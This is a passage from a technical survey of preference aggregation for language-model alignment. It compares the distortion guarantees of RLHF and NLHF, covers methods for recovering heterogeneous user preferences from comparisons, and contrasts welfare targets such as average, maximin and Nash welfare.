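Sometimes the chosen policy has to randomise. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, each response loses to one of the others. NLHF gives A, B and C 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, which ties with all three. If any policy is permitted, NLHF's policy is the von Neumann winner mentioned earlier. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

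The proof also works when both players must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. NLHF then guarantees the same fraction of the best average utility available within that limit. Developers usually apply a KL penalty instead, but Gölz and colleagues show that the penalised policy is also the solution for some fixed limit. The guarantee therefore also holds with a penalty, but only relative to policies no further from the reference than the one NLHF returns.

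With n comparisons instead of unlimited data, the guarantee is weaker by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n and also depends on how often the rarest response appears. The analysis covers one prompt with a fixed list of responses. For 1,000 equally common responses, the bound becomes useful only after many millions of comparisons on that prompt.

### RLHF's weaker guarantee

With no KL limit, RLHF gives the response with the highest Borda count. That response may lose to the best one head to head, so a single use of the inequality isn't enough. Gölz and colleagues use it once to compare the Borda winner with the average response in the data, and again to compare both with the best response. The resulting upper bound on distortion is the square of NLHF's. They also prove a lower bound for RLHF with three or more responses, which shows that its actual distortion is higher than NLHF's.

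| Sharpness β | NLHF, and the minimum for any method | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

The value of 3.48 comes from a case in which response X ties with Y and beats Z 50.9% of the time, while Z very narrowly beats Y. If Y makes up nearly all the responses in the data, Z has the highest Borda count because it beats Y. But X has an average utility of 0.034, and Z has only 0.0098. NLHF would not choose Z, because X beats it directly.

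A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Suppose β = 10, and about 0.045% of users value B at 1 and both A and C at 0, while the rest value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. B then wins 0.050% of its comparisons with C, and A wins 0.035%. If C makes up almost all the responses in the data, these percentages determine how A and B rank, and B gets a higher reward than A, even though A would beat B 73% of the time in a direct comparison.

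None of this matters if the policy can give C, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy splits its responses between A and B and almost never gives C. A KL limit can then allow any mix of A and B but prevent the policy from giving C often. RLHF gives B almost every time, although A is about 220 times as good on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β in such cases, whereas NLHF's remains near β/2. RLHF's bounds also apply to DPO, which learns the same policy in this model.

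### When the pairs are not independent

The Borda result requires the two responses in each pair to come independently from the same distribution. Gölz and colleagues prove that without this condition, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any given β. A case with four responses, β = 5 and two equally large groups of users suggests why.

| Response | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average utility | Fitted reward |
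|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| R | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| S | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.22 |

Suppose that nearly all comparisons are between P and Q, Q and R, or R and S. Q beats P 74.7% of the time, Q beats R 71.2% of the time, and R beats S 59.7% of the time. The fitted gaps are 1.08, 0.91 and 0.39, so the model places S below P, even though half of users prefer S to P and no one prefers P to S.

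The error comes from adding gaps along the chain. Because the logistic curve flattens, going up from P to Q in one large step adds less reward than going back down in smaller steps subtracts. If people compared P and S each against the same mix of opponents, S could not have the lower Borda count. If the reference policy gives only P and S with noticeable frequency, and the KL limit allows it, RLHF moves towards P. Average utility then approaches zero, whereas always giving S would yield 0.10, so the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

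Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, and it pairs new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than another model on the list. The theory doesn't rule this out, but they did not measure whether it happens.

### Distortion as regret

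If the best policy has average utility V* and a method settles on one with average utility V*/D, the method loses V*(1 − 1/D) in every episode. When D is above 1, more labels do not reduce this loss, so regret against average utility grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K.

The population with the largest ratio does not have the largest loss. In the example with a ratio of 2.53, a method that misses X loses only 0.015 per episode. Suppose instead that 41.6% of users value X at 1 and the rest value every other response at 0.35, again with β = 5. All comparisons are still even, but X has an average utility of 0.416 and each other response has 0.204. If the list is long, any learner loses about 0.21 per episode, which adds up to 2,100 over 10,000 episodes and 210,000 over a million.

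Choosing which pairs to compare doesn't help, because either response in any pair is equally likely to win. If the target is average utility and each user gives one comparison, no algorithm can therefore guarantee regret that grows more slowly than K. The √K bounds for a single objective still hold, because their target is R*. Regret can grow more slowly than K with a weaker target. If it counts only the shortfall below 39% of the best average utility, NLHF's error of about 1/√n adds up to roughly √K for a fixed list of responses.

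Distortion also depends on where zero utility lies, which can't be determined from comparisons. Adding 1 to every utility in the first example leaves every label and every loss unchanged but reduces the ratio from 2.53 to 1.01. The zero point in the bounds comes from the assumption that utilities lie between 0 and 1, so a percentage such as 40% means little unless zero utility has a real meaning.

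These bounds all describe the worst possible population. In the main A and B example with β = 5, RLHF and NLHF both choose B and lose no utility. At β = 50, both choose A and the ratio is 1.94, although NLHF's guarantee allows a ratio of up to 25. A distortion of 2.53 therefore doesn't mean that a typical system delivers 40% of the utility it could.

### A defence of RLHF

The exponential loss requires a large mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. Here, C dominates the comparisons but is almost absent from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens under a KL limit when the compared responses come from the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, report that RLHF's distortion in that case grows only in proportion to β, as NLHF's does.

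They keep the Bradley–Terry users but change two other assumptions. Their version of RLHF clips extreme values of the fitted rewards before it trains the policy. They also limit the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy through a quantity B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the reference policy. For what they call a representative range of KL strengths, distortion grows as βB, apart from logarithmic factors. Distortion therefore grows much more slowly than the ratio itself, since B is at least 6.9 if some response is a thousand times as common in the data as under the reference policy, and at least 13.8 if it is a million times as common.

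This is a good answer to the claim that diverse preferences alone make RLHF fail badly. A developer can meet the matching condition by drawing both responses independently from the reference policy. Reusing comparisons of other models' responses breaks this condition, and collecting new comparisons after the policy has moved away from its reference can break it too.

The result bounds RLHF's distortion only up to a constant factor, so RLHF can still do worse than NLHF in the worst case. Without clipping or a KL limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is twice NLHF's, even if the distributions match. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes RLHF with matching distributions as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. That claim is stronger than the theorem supports, because even the optimal guarantee at β = 5 allows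 average utility to fall 60% below the best possible.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Average utility can be high for the whole population but low for some of its members. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the NLHF guarantee to every group in a list fixed in advance. The system must know which groups each user belongs to, for example from account settings, and can then treat users differently.

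If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF on each one separately. But a user may belong to several groups, such as parents, coffee experts and people who work from home, and can receive only one response. Running NLHF on every combination of memberships would split the data too finely, since 20 groups can produce about a million combinations.

GLHF, the method of Brodkey and colleagues, keeps one policy per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the policies and weights of all those groups. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds of training. Among the members of every group, no single fixed policy within the KL limit beats this final policy by more than a small margin. By the same straight-line argument, each group gets at least 1/2.53 of its own best average utility at β = 5, minus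 a sampling error.

Ignoring smaller terms, the margin after n comparisons is proportional to

√((m − 1) · log G / (n · p)),

where m is the number of responses, G the number of groups and p the group's share of the population. The factor m − 1 applies if each comparison pits a response from the current policy against a random other one. If the pairs are entirely random, the factor is m(m − 1)/2, which is five times as large for ten responses.

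Suppose there are ten responses to one prompt and 100 groups, the smallest with 5% of users. With a KL limit of 0.5, β = 5 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's full formula gives about 73 million comparisons as enough to keep the sampling error in average utility below 0.02, or 370 million with random pairs. Raising the number of groups to 10,000 increases the 73 million only to 116 million, but halving the smallest group's share roughly doubles the 73 million. These numbers are proven to be sufficient, but the method may need far fewer comparisons in practice.

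The guarantee is much better for groups whose members want similar things. Suppose members would average 0.80 if each received their personal favourite, and the best single policy for the group gives them 0.78. At β = 5, GLHF falls short of that policy by at most 1.53 times the 0.02 difference, plus sampling error. This guarantees the group about 0.75, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.31. If a group's labels carry no information about its members' preferences, the general bound is again the best possible.

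Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person in the training data, and measured distortion for six overlapping groups. With error-free choices, a case with no theoretical guarantee, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF. At β = 4, the averages were 1.09 and 1.27, well below the worst-case bound of 2.07.

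Picking a coffee at random gave 1.12, so NLHF served the worst-off group worse than no training at all. It raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The random policy's low figure also shows that there was little utility to lose in this test. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups after seeing the coffee data and looked for some whose preferences differed from the average, so the gap between the two methods may be larger than it would be for groups chosen without seeing the data.

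## Whether separate groups' preferences can be recovered from comparisons

GLHF's guarantee for each group of users requires data on which groups each user belongs to. Many preference datasets don't record this, so a developer may hope to infer the groups from the labels. One comparison per anonymous user isn't enough to identify them, however many users there are. Small changes to data collection, such as asking people to choose among three responses or linking two labels from the same person, can reveal much more.

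### Two populations with the same win rates

Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between responses A, B and C, and picks at random. In a second population, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Comparisons between any two responses split 50–50 in both populations, so a reward model gives all three responses the same score in both.

The best policy still differs between the two populations. In the first, it makes no difference which response anyone gets, but in the second, a system that learned which group each person belonged to could give everyone their preferred response.

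Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because the indifferent population produces all six possible orders equally often, while the divided one produces only two. First choices alone are also enough, since each response is the first choice of a third of the indifferent population, but no one in the divided population puts B first.

### One choice from three options

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) turn this idea into a general result in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with personal weights θ. A user picks each option with probability proportional to e^(reward), which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model. They aim to recover the distribution of θ across the population.

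One binary comparison per user isn't enough to recover separate groups' preferences. If half of users have weights θ and half have −θ, and two responses differ by z in their features, the first response wins with probability ½σ(θ·z) + ½σ(−θ·z) = ½. This holds for every pair and every θ, so the labels have the same distribution whether users hold strong opposing views, hold weak ones, or are indifferent.

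For three or more options, Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem from econometrics by Fox and others. The distribution of θ is identifiable if:

- each user chooses a favourite from at least three options (a full ranking is unnecessary);
- the options' features can take any value in some region around zero;
- users' weights are independent of the features of the options they see;
- the averages m_l of |θ|^l are finite for every l ≥ 1, and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l is infinite. This is Carleman's condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy.

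To see how the third option helps, suppose half of users give A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Users still split evenly between any two options. But when they choose from all three, A and C each get 44% of choices and B gets only 12%. In this model, adding C doesn't change how often one person picks A relative to B. If everyone had the same preferences, an even split on every pair would therefore mean that each option got a third of the choices when all three were offered. B's low share shows that users' preferences differ.

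This inference depends heavily on the choice model. If adding a third response changes how attractive the other two look to one person, the method will wrongly count that effect as a difference between people. The condition on features is also idealised, since a dataset of texts covers only finitely many points. The theorem assumes unlimited users, so it doesn't establish how many a developer would need.

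Under the same conditions, single binary comparisons can identify the average of the weights θ, but not their spread. When two responses have nearly the same features, reward gaps are small and the win rate follows the average gap. This doesn't contradict the distortion bounds, which allow any utilities and assume no link between similar responses. Estimating the average this way takes many labels because the comparisons are nearly even.

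The paper's proof covers only one comparison per user, although the subtitle refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences" and the abstract extends the negative result to any finite amount of data per user. The counterexample fails with two comparisons from each user, because someone with a reward gap of 2 gives the same answer twice 79% of the time, while someone who is indifferent does so 50% of the time. Expanding the joint probability of the two labels around z = 0 gives the moments that cannot be recovered from single labels, so two linked comparisons per user would also identify the distribution under the theorem's other conditions.

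### Sorting annotators into types

Chidambaram and colleagues learn the groups in practice by combining DPO with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for data from a mixture of unknown sources. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, assumes a fixed number of annotator types and trains one policy for each. It requires a record of which labels came from the same annotator, but not of the annotator's type.

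1. Start with one copy of the language model per type, and assume that all types are equally common.
2. For each annotator and type, multiply the type's estimated share of the population by the probability that its policy assigns to each of the annotator's recorded choices. Rescale the results to sum to one. These are the annotator's membership weights.
3. Set each type's share to its average membership weight.
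4. Retrain each policy with DPO, counting every label in proportion to its annotator's membership weight for that type.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose there are two equally common types, and each of an annotator's choices has probability 0.8 under the first type's policy and 0.5 under the second's. The annotator's weight for the first type is 62% after one label and 99% after ten such labels. The number of labels per annotator therefore matters a great deal for sorting individuals into types, even where one label each would be enough to identify the overall mixture.

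The copies can't all start the same, because every annotator would then get equal weights for every type and the policies would never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues make the first assignment with K-means, a simpler clustering method. They acknowledge that the result depends on this starting point and that the algorithm can get stuck.

One experiment used simulated users based on opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 1,500 training users who each answered 32 questions. Each country was scored using the learned policy that suited it best. EM-DPO favoured the preferred answers by a wider margin than a single DPO model in all four countries, but its average accuracy was only slightly higher (73.5% against 73.0%), and it was less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Its margins were also wider than those of models trained with the true country labels, which were slightly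 more accurate at 74.0%. The margin therefore seems to measure confidence as much as correctness.

To test the theory directly, Chidambaram and colleagues ran another experiment that simulated three personalities choosing between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The second personality had exactly the opposite weights to the first, and each user supplied one choice.

| Method | Accuracy, personality 1 | Accuracy, personality 2 (opposite) | Accuracy, personality 3 |
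|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models with true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Choosing among three options instead of two helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but not with the third personality. A choice from three also carries more information than a choice from two, which may explain part of the gain. The third option raised accuracy for the opposed personalities by 7 and 3 points with EM-DPO, and by about 1.5 points with K-means clustering. EM-DPO was still far less accurate than the models that were given the true types. Identifiability guarantees success only with unlimited data, which this experiment was far from having.

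### Repeated questions and the option to abstain

A developer may only want to know what kind of disagreement the labels contain. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, answer this for a single pair of responses without assuming linear rewards or a link function. They describe each person by a balance, which is the person's probability of preferring A minus their probability of preferring B. Three numbers then describe the population:

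- μ is the average balance;
- τ is the variance of the balance between people, or persistent disagreement;
- α is the share of answers in which the person has no strict preference, such as a tie or a refusal to judge.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference, when forced to choose, pick either option with equal probability. Anonymous forced choices then reveal only μ. If A wins 70% of comparisons, μ is 0.4, but α could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. The same labels could come from people who all lean slightly towards A, from two firmly opposed groups, or from a population in which many people have no preference.

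Asking the same person twice reveals τ, because

(disagreement rate between two people) − (disagreement rate of one person with themselves) = τ/2.

In an earlier example, different annotators agreed 73% of the time and individuals repeated their own answers 82% of the time. The disagreement rates are 27% and 18%, so τ is 0.18. This assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on memory of the first. If people remember their first answers and try to be consistent, this estimate of τ will be too large.

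Letting people abstain reveals α but not τ, so a developer who wants both needs both kinds of data. Suppose a developer wants to know, with 95% confidence, whether τ and α lie above chosen thresholds, and each is at least 0.1 away from its threshold. For each question, the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues then requires about 61,000 single labels, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 labels with an option to abstain. Their simulations needed far fewer labels but used artificial data built to match the theory.

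### One policy for everyone

Even if the developer can identify different types of user, the system may have to give them all the same answers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single policy should then maximise the average reward across user types. Their argument starts from the fact that comparisons can't reveal a constant added to all of one type's rewards. Adding 5, for example, changes none of that type's preferences, so it shouldn't change which response is best overall.

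Many rules for combining rewards fail this test. Suppose type 1 values A at 3 and B at 1, while type 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. A rule that maximises the lowest reward picks B. If type 2's rewards were 5 and 6 instead, the labels would be the same, but the rule would pick A. The average reward is 0.5 higher for A in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any rule that passes is a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant. Weighting each user equally gives the average.

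The proof covers rules that depend only on the types' rewards for the response in question. Regret compares a response with the best one for each type, so adding a constant to all of a type's rewards doesn't change it, and a rule that minimises the largest regret can also pass the test. Averaging also requires a common scale, which labels don't provide when some types choose more consistently than others.

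The average reward is not learnable from anonymous comparisons in general, but Shirali and colleagues show that a little information about annotators helps. Suppose half of users have a reward gap of 2 in favour of A and half are indifferent, so the average gap is 1. A wins 69% of comparisons, and a pooled Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of only 0.80 because the logistic curve flattens. A better approximation adds a term for the variance between users:

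win rate ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ σ″(average gap) × variance,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. With the true variance of 1, solving this equation gives a gap of 1.03.

Estimating the variance requires two labels from the same person. In this example, a user prefers A on two independent occasions 51.3% of the time, compared with 0.69² = 47.7% if everyone had the same preferences. Dividing this difference by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives a variance of 0.94, close to the true value. Shirali and colleagues train a model to jointly predict one person's labels on any two comparisons, then apply it to the same comparison repeated, so no one has to judge the same pair twice.

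This correction, which they build into DPO, is only approximate. For a single pair, it can't change which response ranks higher unless the variance exceeds 4, and above that, several different gaps may fit the same win rate. The correction can still change the overall ranking when there are many responses. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between the types, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

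### Accurate but wasteful use of labels

If one member of every type labels each pair, a method can be consistent, meaning it reaches the best policy for average reward as the data grow. Shirali and colleagues do this by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all types prefer A, as opposed to all preferring B, are e raised to the sum of the types' reward gaps between A and B. The logarithm of these odds, divided by the number of types, is the average gap.

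For example, suppose three equally common types have gaps of 4, −1.2 and −1.2, so A is better by 0.53 on average. A wins only 48.2% of pooled comparisons, so a pooled reward model picks B. All three types choose A 5.26% of the time and all choose B 1.06% of the time, a ratio of 4.95, or e^1.6. Dividing 1.6 by the number of types gives the correct average gap of 0.53. However, the method discards about 94% of the labels because the types disagree. With ten types that each choose at random, it would discard 99.8%.

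Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of methods. With more than three types, any consistent loss function that trains the policy directly and depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The probability of a particular split depends on each type's preferences, but a single policy represents only the average of those preferences.

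A developer can avoid the problem by fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores, and using the average to relabel the data for DPO. This uses all the labels, but it requires training and storing several models.

To test the agreement method, Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Llama 3 8B models fine-tuned on pooled labels agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases as reward models and 67.4% as DPO policies. Models fine-tuned on unanimous labels agreed in 93.9% and 71.7% of cases, respectively. The simulation drew fresh labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the agreement method used many more labels. The experiment shows that the method works, but not that it is a good use of a fixed labelling budget.

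### Personal rewards with shared features

If the dataset records who gave each label, a developer can also learn a reward for each person, but fitting these rewards separately takes too much data. Chidambaram and colleagues note that, with linear rewards, each person must compare at least as many different pairs as there are features. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so each person would have to compare at least 4,096 pairs, and each win rate would have to be known exactly.

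*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this burden by assuming that people differ in only a few ways. One shared function turns a language model's features into a shorter list of features, and each person has their own weights on that list. Everyone's labels help train the shared function, while each person's weights depend mainly on their own labels.

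With 4,096 original features and 1,000 users, fitting a separate linear reward for each user requires about 4.1 million parameters. If the users instead share a linear function that maps the original features to ten new ones, that function has 40,960 parameters and the personal weights add 10,000, for a total of about 51,000.

As a rule of thumb, the squared error of such a fit is proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of labels. For N users with n labels each, d original features and s shared ones, this gives roughly

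(s × d)/(N × n) + s/n.

| Users | Labels per user | Error from the shared function | Error from personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.008 | 0.02 |

These numbers omit constants, so only their relative sizes matter. Separate models trained on 50 labels each would have an error of 4,096/50, or about 82, on the same scale. Recruiting more users improves the estimate of the shared function but not of any one person's weights. If each user gives a fixed number of labels, a personalised policy can therefore still lose some reward for each user, however many others join.

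Sharing also requires diverse users. Park and colleagues assume that the users' weights, taken together, cover every dimension of the shared features. If no one in the data cares whether an answer cites its sources, for example, the labels provide no training signal for representing citations, and the shared function may work poorly for a later user who does care.

A second approach by Park and colleagues sorts users into clusters and fits one reward to each. Each reward then has more labels, which lowers the random error, but differences within a cluster add bias. Personal weights work better than larger clusters only when people give many labels.

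### Detecting hidden context from a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning looks for signs of hidden context in anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested two versions. One predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The other assigns probabilities to a fixed list of evenly spaced scores. Both assume that the scores of the two responses vary independently, and both choose the predictions that make the recorded labels most probable.

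If two responses' mean scores differ by 1, the better one wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. The method therefore gives a wide distribution to a response that often loses to generally worse ones and beats generally better ones. In a simulation where a hidden variable affected only some of the options, those options received the widest distributions.

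To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = (variance of mean scores between responses) / (that variance + average variance within a response).

A value near 1 means that the responses explain nearly all the variation in scores, and a lower value suggests hidden context. The value was calculated for the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, separately and combined.

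| Training labels | r², mean and standard deviation | r², fixed list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Under both versions, r² was lowest for the combined labels. But r² for the harmlessness labels alone under the second version was the same as r² for the combined labels under the first, so r² can be used to compare datasets under one version, but no single value can serve as a warning threshold for both. Predicting a distribution did not by itself make the reward model safer. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by mean score, the two versions scored the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt higher in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. The improvement described earlier came from ranking by the low end of the distribution.

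The fitted spread does not measure how much people differ. In both populations at the start of this section, people split evenly on every pair, so equal means fit perfectly with any spread. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous labels, as this one does, can reliably estimate the variance in reward gaps between users. The method can also miss large differences in people's scores. If half of people score A at 10 and B at 9, and the rest score them at 1 and 0, everyone prefers A by one point and the labels show no sign of a spread. A wide distribution is a reason to look more closely at a response, but finding out why people disagree about it requires one of the richer kinds of data below.

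| Data collected | What becomes identifiable | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison per anonymous user | Pooled win rates; also average weights, if rewards are linear and features vary continuously around zero | Whether people disagree persistently, and what groups they form |
| One choice from three or more options per anonymous user | The distribution of preferences, under the four conditions above and linear rewards | Which preferences a particular user has |
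| Two labels from the same person on one pair | Persistent disagreement on that pair | How many people have no preference |
| Comparisons with an option to abstain | The share of answers with no strict preference | Whether the other answers reflect persistent disagreement |
| Repeated labels and an option to abstain | Both of these quantities | Whether persistent disagreement comes from bias or from different goals |
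| A label from every known type on each pair | The average reward gap between responses, under Bradley–Terry | Differences between people of the same type |
| Many varied comparisons from each known user | Each user's own reward gaps, under a known link function | Whether a user who chooses more consistently also cares more |

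## Choosing a target for several objectives, and the guarantees for each

A developer who knew exactly how much every group values every response would still have to decide how to weigh one group's gains against another's losses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* argues that the training objective can't settle this, because it already contains an answer. This choice also affects how many labels a method needs and how much annotators can gain by exaggerating.

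### Four responses and four targets

Suppose 60% of users belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2, and the developer knows both groups' utilities for four responses.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average utility | Lower utility | Product | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.62** | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.5** | 0.25 | **0.5** |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
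| D | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.4 | **0.28** | 0.6 |

Average utility counts a gain equally whoever receives it. Replacing D with A raises utility by 0.2 for each member of group 1 and lowers it by 0.2 for each member of group 2. Since group 1 is larger, the average rises.

Maximising the utility of the worst-off group selects B. Under this target, no benefit to other people justifies a loss to the worst-off group. Group size doesn't matter, so it would still select B if group 1 contained 99% of users.

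The product of utilities, which economists call Nash welfare, depends on proportional gains and losses. Replacing D with A would raise group 1's utility by 29% but halve group 2's, so D wins. Group size doesn't affect the product unless each utility is raised to the power of its group's share, and D also wins with that weighting.

A group's regret here is the utility it would get from its favourite response minus the utility it actually gets. Group 1 loses 0.4 if it gets B instead of A, and group 2 loses 0.5 if it gets B instead of C. Minimising the largest regret gives priority to the group that gives up the most, even if that group is already better off than the others.

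Three of these targets belong to one family of rules that differ only in an exponent, α. Zhong and colleagues cite a result that any rule meeting six conditions, including equal treatment of all parties and a preference for more equal outcomes, belongs to this family. The rule is the sum of utilities at α = 1 and the product at α = 0, and it approaches the lowest utility as α falls towards minus infinity. If each user counts as one party, A wins when α is above about 0.6, D wins between −3 and 0.6, and B wins below −3. The six conditions don't determine α, so the developer has to choose how much inequality to accept.

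Comparisons also don't determine the level or scale of each group's utilities. The table shows how two changes to group 2's utilities affect the choice. Both changes can leave every label the same, as long as the sharpness is halved when the utilities are doubled.

| Group 2's utilities | Average | Worst-off group | Product | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | A | B | D | B |
| All 0.4 higher | A | D | D | B |
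| All doubled | C | D | D | C |

The product's choice stays the same after both changes here, but adding 0.6 instead of 0.4 would make it choose A. Zhong and colleagues remove this dependence by measuring each group's utility from its worst available response. In the original example, that subtracts 0.1 from group 1's utilities and 0.2 from group 2's, and B and D tie with a product of 0.12. But the result now depends on the worst response. Adding a fifth response worth 0.1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2 lowers group 2's zero point and makes D the winner, although no one would want the new response.

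Regret has a similar weakness at the other end of the scale. Adding a fifth response worth 1.2 to group 1 and nothing to group 2 would raise group 1's regret for every other response. D would then replace B as the response with the smallest maximum regret.

### Learning utilities for each group

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* and earlier work show that average reward can't be learned from anonymous comparisons. Zhong and colleagues therefore assume that every label records which party (a person or a group) supplied it. They study a fixed dataset with n comparisons from each of M parties.

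Each party's reward depends on d known features through only s shared directions, as with the shared features in the last section. The method uses everyone's labels to find these directions and fit all the rewards together. It then builds a confidence set for each party and applies the pessimistic strategy described earlier to a welfare target instead of a single reward.

Ignoring constants and a small term, each party's estimation error is at most

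√(s²/n + d·s²·log d/(M·n)),

and the policy's shortfall under the product target is at most M × C times this error. The coefficient C measures how well the data cover the responses that matter.

With 100 features, three shared directions, 10,000 comparisons per party and C = 1, going from ten parties to 100 reduces each party's estimation error from 0.21 to 0.07, because more parties provide more data about the shared directions. But the bound on the shortfall rises from 2.1 to 7.1, because it adds up the errors of all the parties.

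For the product target, Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to M, so some growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Once the shared directions are well estimated, keeping the upper bound constant requires labels per party to grow as M², so doubling the number of parties requires eight times as many labels in total. The upper bound can also be too large to be informative. If ten parties each have a utility of 0.5, their product is about 0.001, far below an error bound of 2.1.

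The average target is easier to learn. The theorem of Zhong and colleagues has the same factor of M only because it sums the parties' utilities. Dividing by M to get an average removes the factor, so the bound in this example falls from 0.21 to 0.07 as parties are added.

Their bound for the worst-off party also includes the factor M. The factor seems avoidable for a single prompt, because if no party's estimated utility is off by more than 0.1, neither is the estimate of the lowest utility.

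The targets also differ in what the data must cover. For average utility, the labels need to cover only the best policy. The other two targets set each party's zero point at its worst response, so the labels need to cover those responses too. If a response has a distinctive feature that appears in a share q of comparisons, C is roughly 1/√q, which is 2 when q is 25% and 10 when q is 1%. A developer who filters out terrible responses before labelling may therefore make the zero points hard to estimate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a reference policy could supply the zero point instead.

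Under the product target, the learned policy is also close to Pareto efficient. If another response leaves every party at least as well off, it raises no party's utility by more than a small percentage. This percentage has the same kind of bound as the shortfall.

This guarantee compares the policy only with single responses. In the example, no other single response is at least as good as B for both groups. But a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time has an expected utility of 0.5 for group 1, the same as B, and 0.6 for group 2, which is better than B.

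### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF can find such mixtures because it trains a policy that randomises. Chakraborty and colleagues developed the method because they had shown that a single reward can't serve groups with different preferences equally well.

The method first learns the groups as EM-DPO does, by alternately sorting annotators and retraining. But it trains a reward model for each group instead of a policy, and assigns each annotator to only one group.

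Policy training then repeats two steps:

1. Calculate the current policy's average reward for each group and find the lowest.
2. Update the policy with PPO to increase that group's reward minus a KL penalty.

In the four-response example, if the policy always gives A, group 2 has the lower utility, so training moves the policy towards C. When group 2's utility rises above group 1's, training switches to group 1's reward. Without the KL penalty, and with small enough updates, the policy settles near a mixture such as 56% A and 44% C, which gives both groups a utility of 0.55, more than either gets from B.

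The first step requires the groups' reward models to have comparable zero points, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. If group 2's scores were all 1 point higher, group 2 would always appear better off. Training would then follow group 1's reward alone and end at A, which leaves group 2 with 0.2. The algorithm as stated doesn't prevent this. A developer could subtract each group's average reward under the reference policy, but that would favour whichever group the reference policy already served best.

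Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, using three pairs of groups with opposed preferences. GPT-4 simulated 40 users in each group, 30 for training and 10 for testing. After four rounds of sorting, every user was in the correct group. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences.

The table averages the published win rates over the three pairs. Each ratio is the number of users from the first group per user from the second when training a single reward model.

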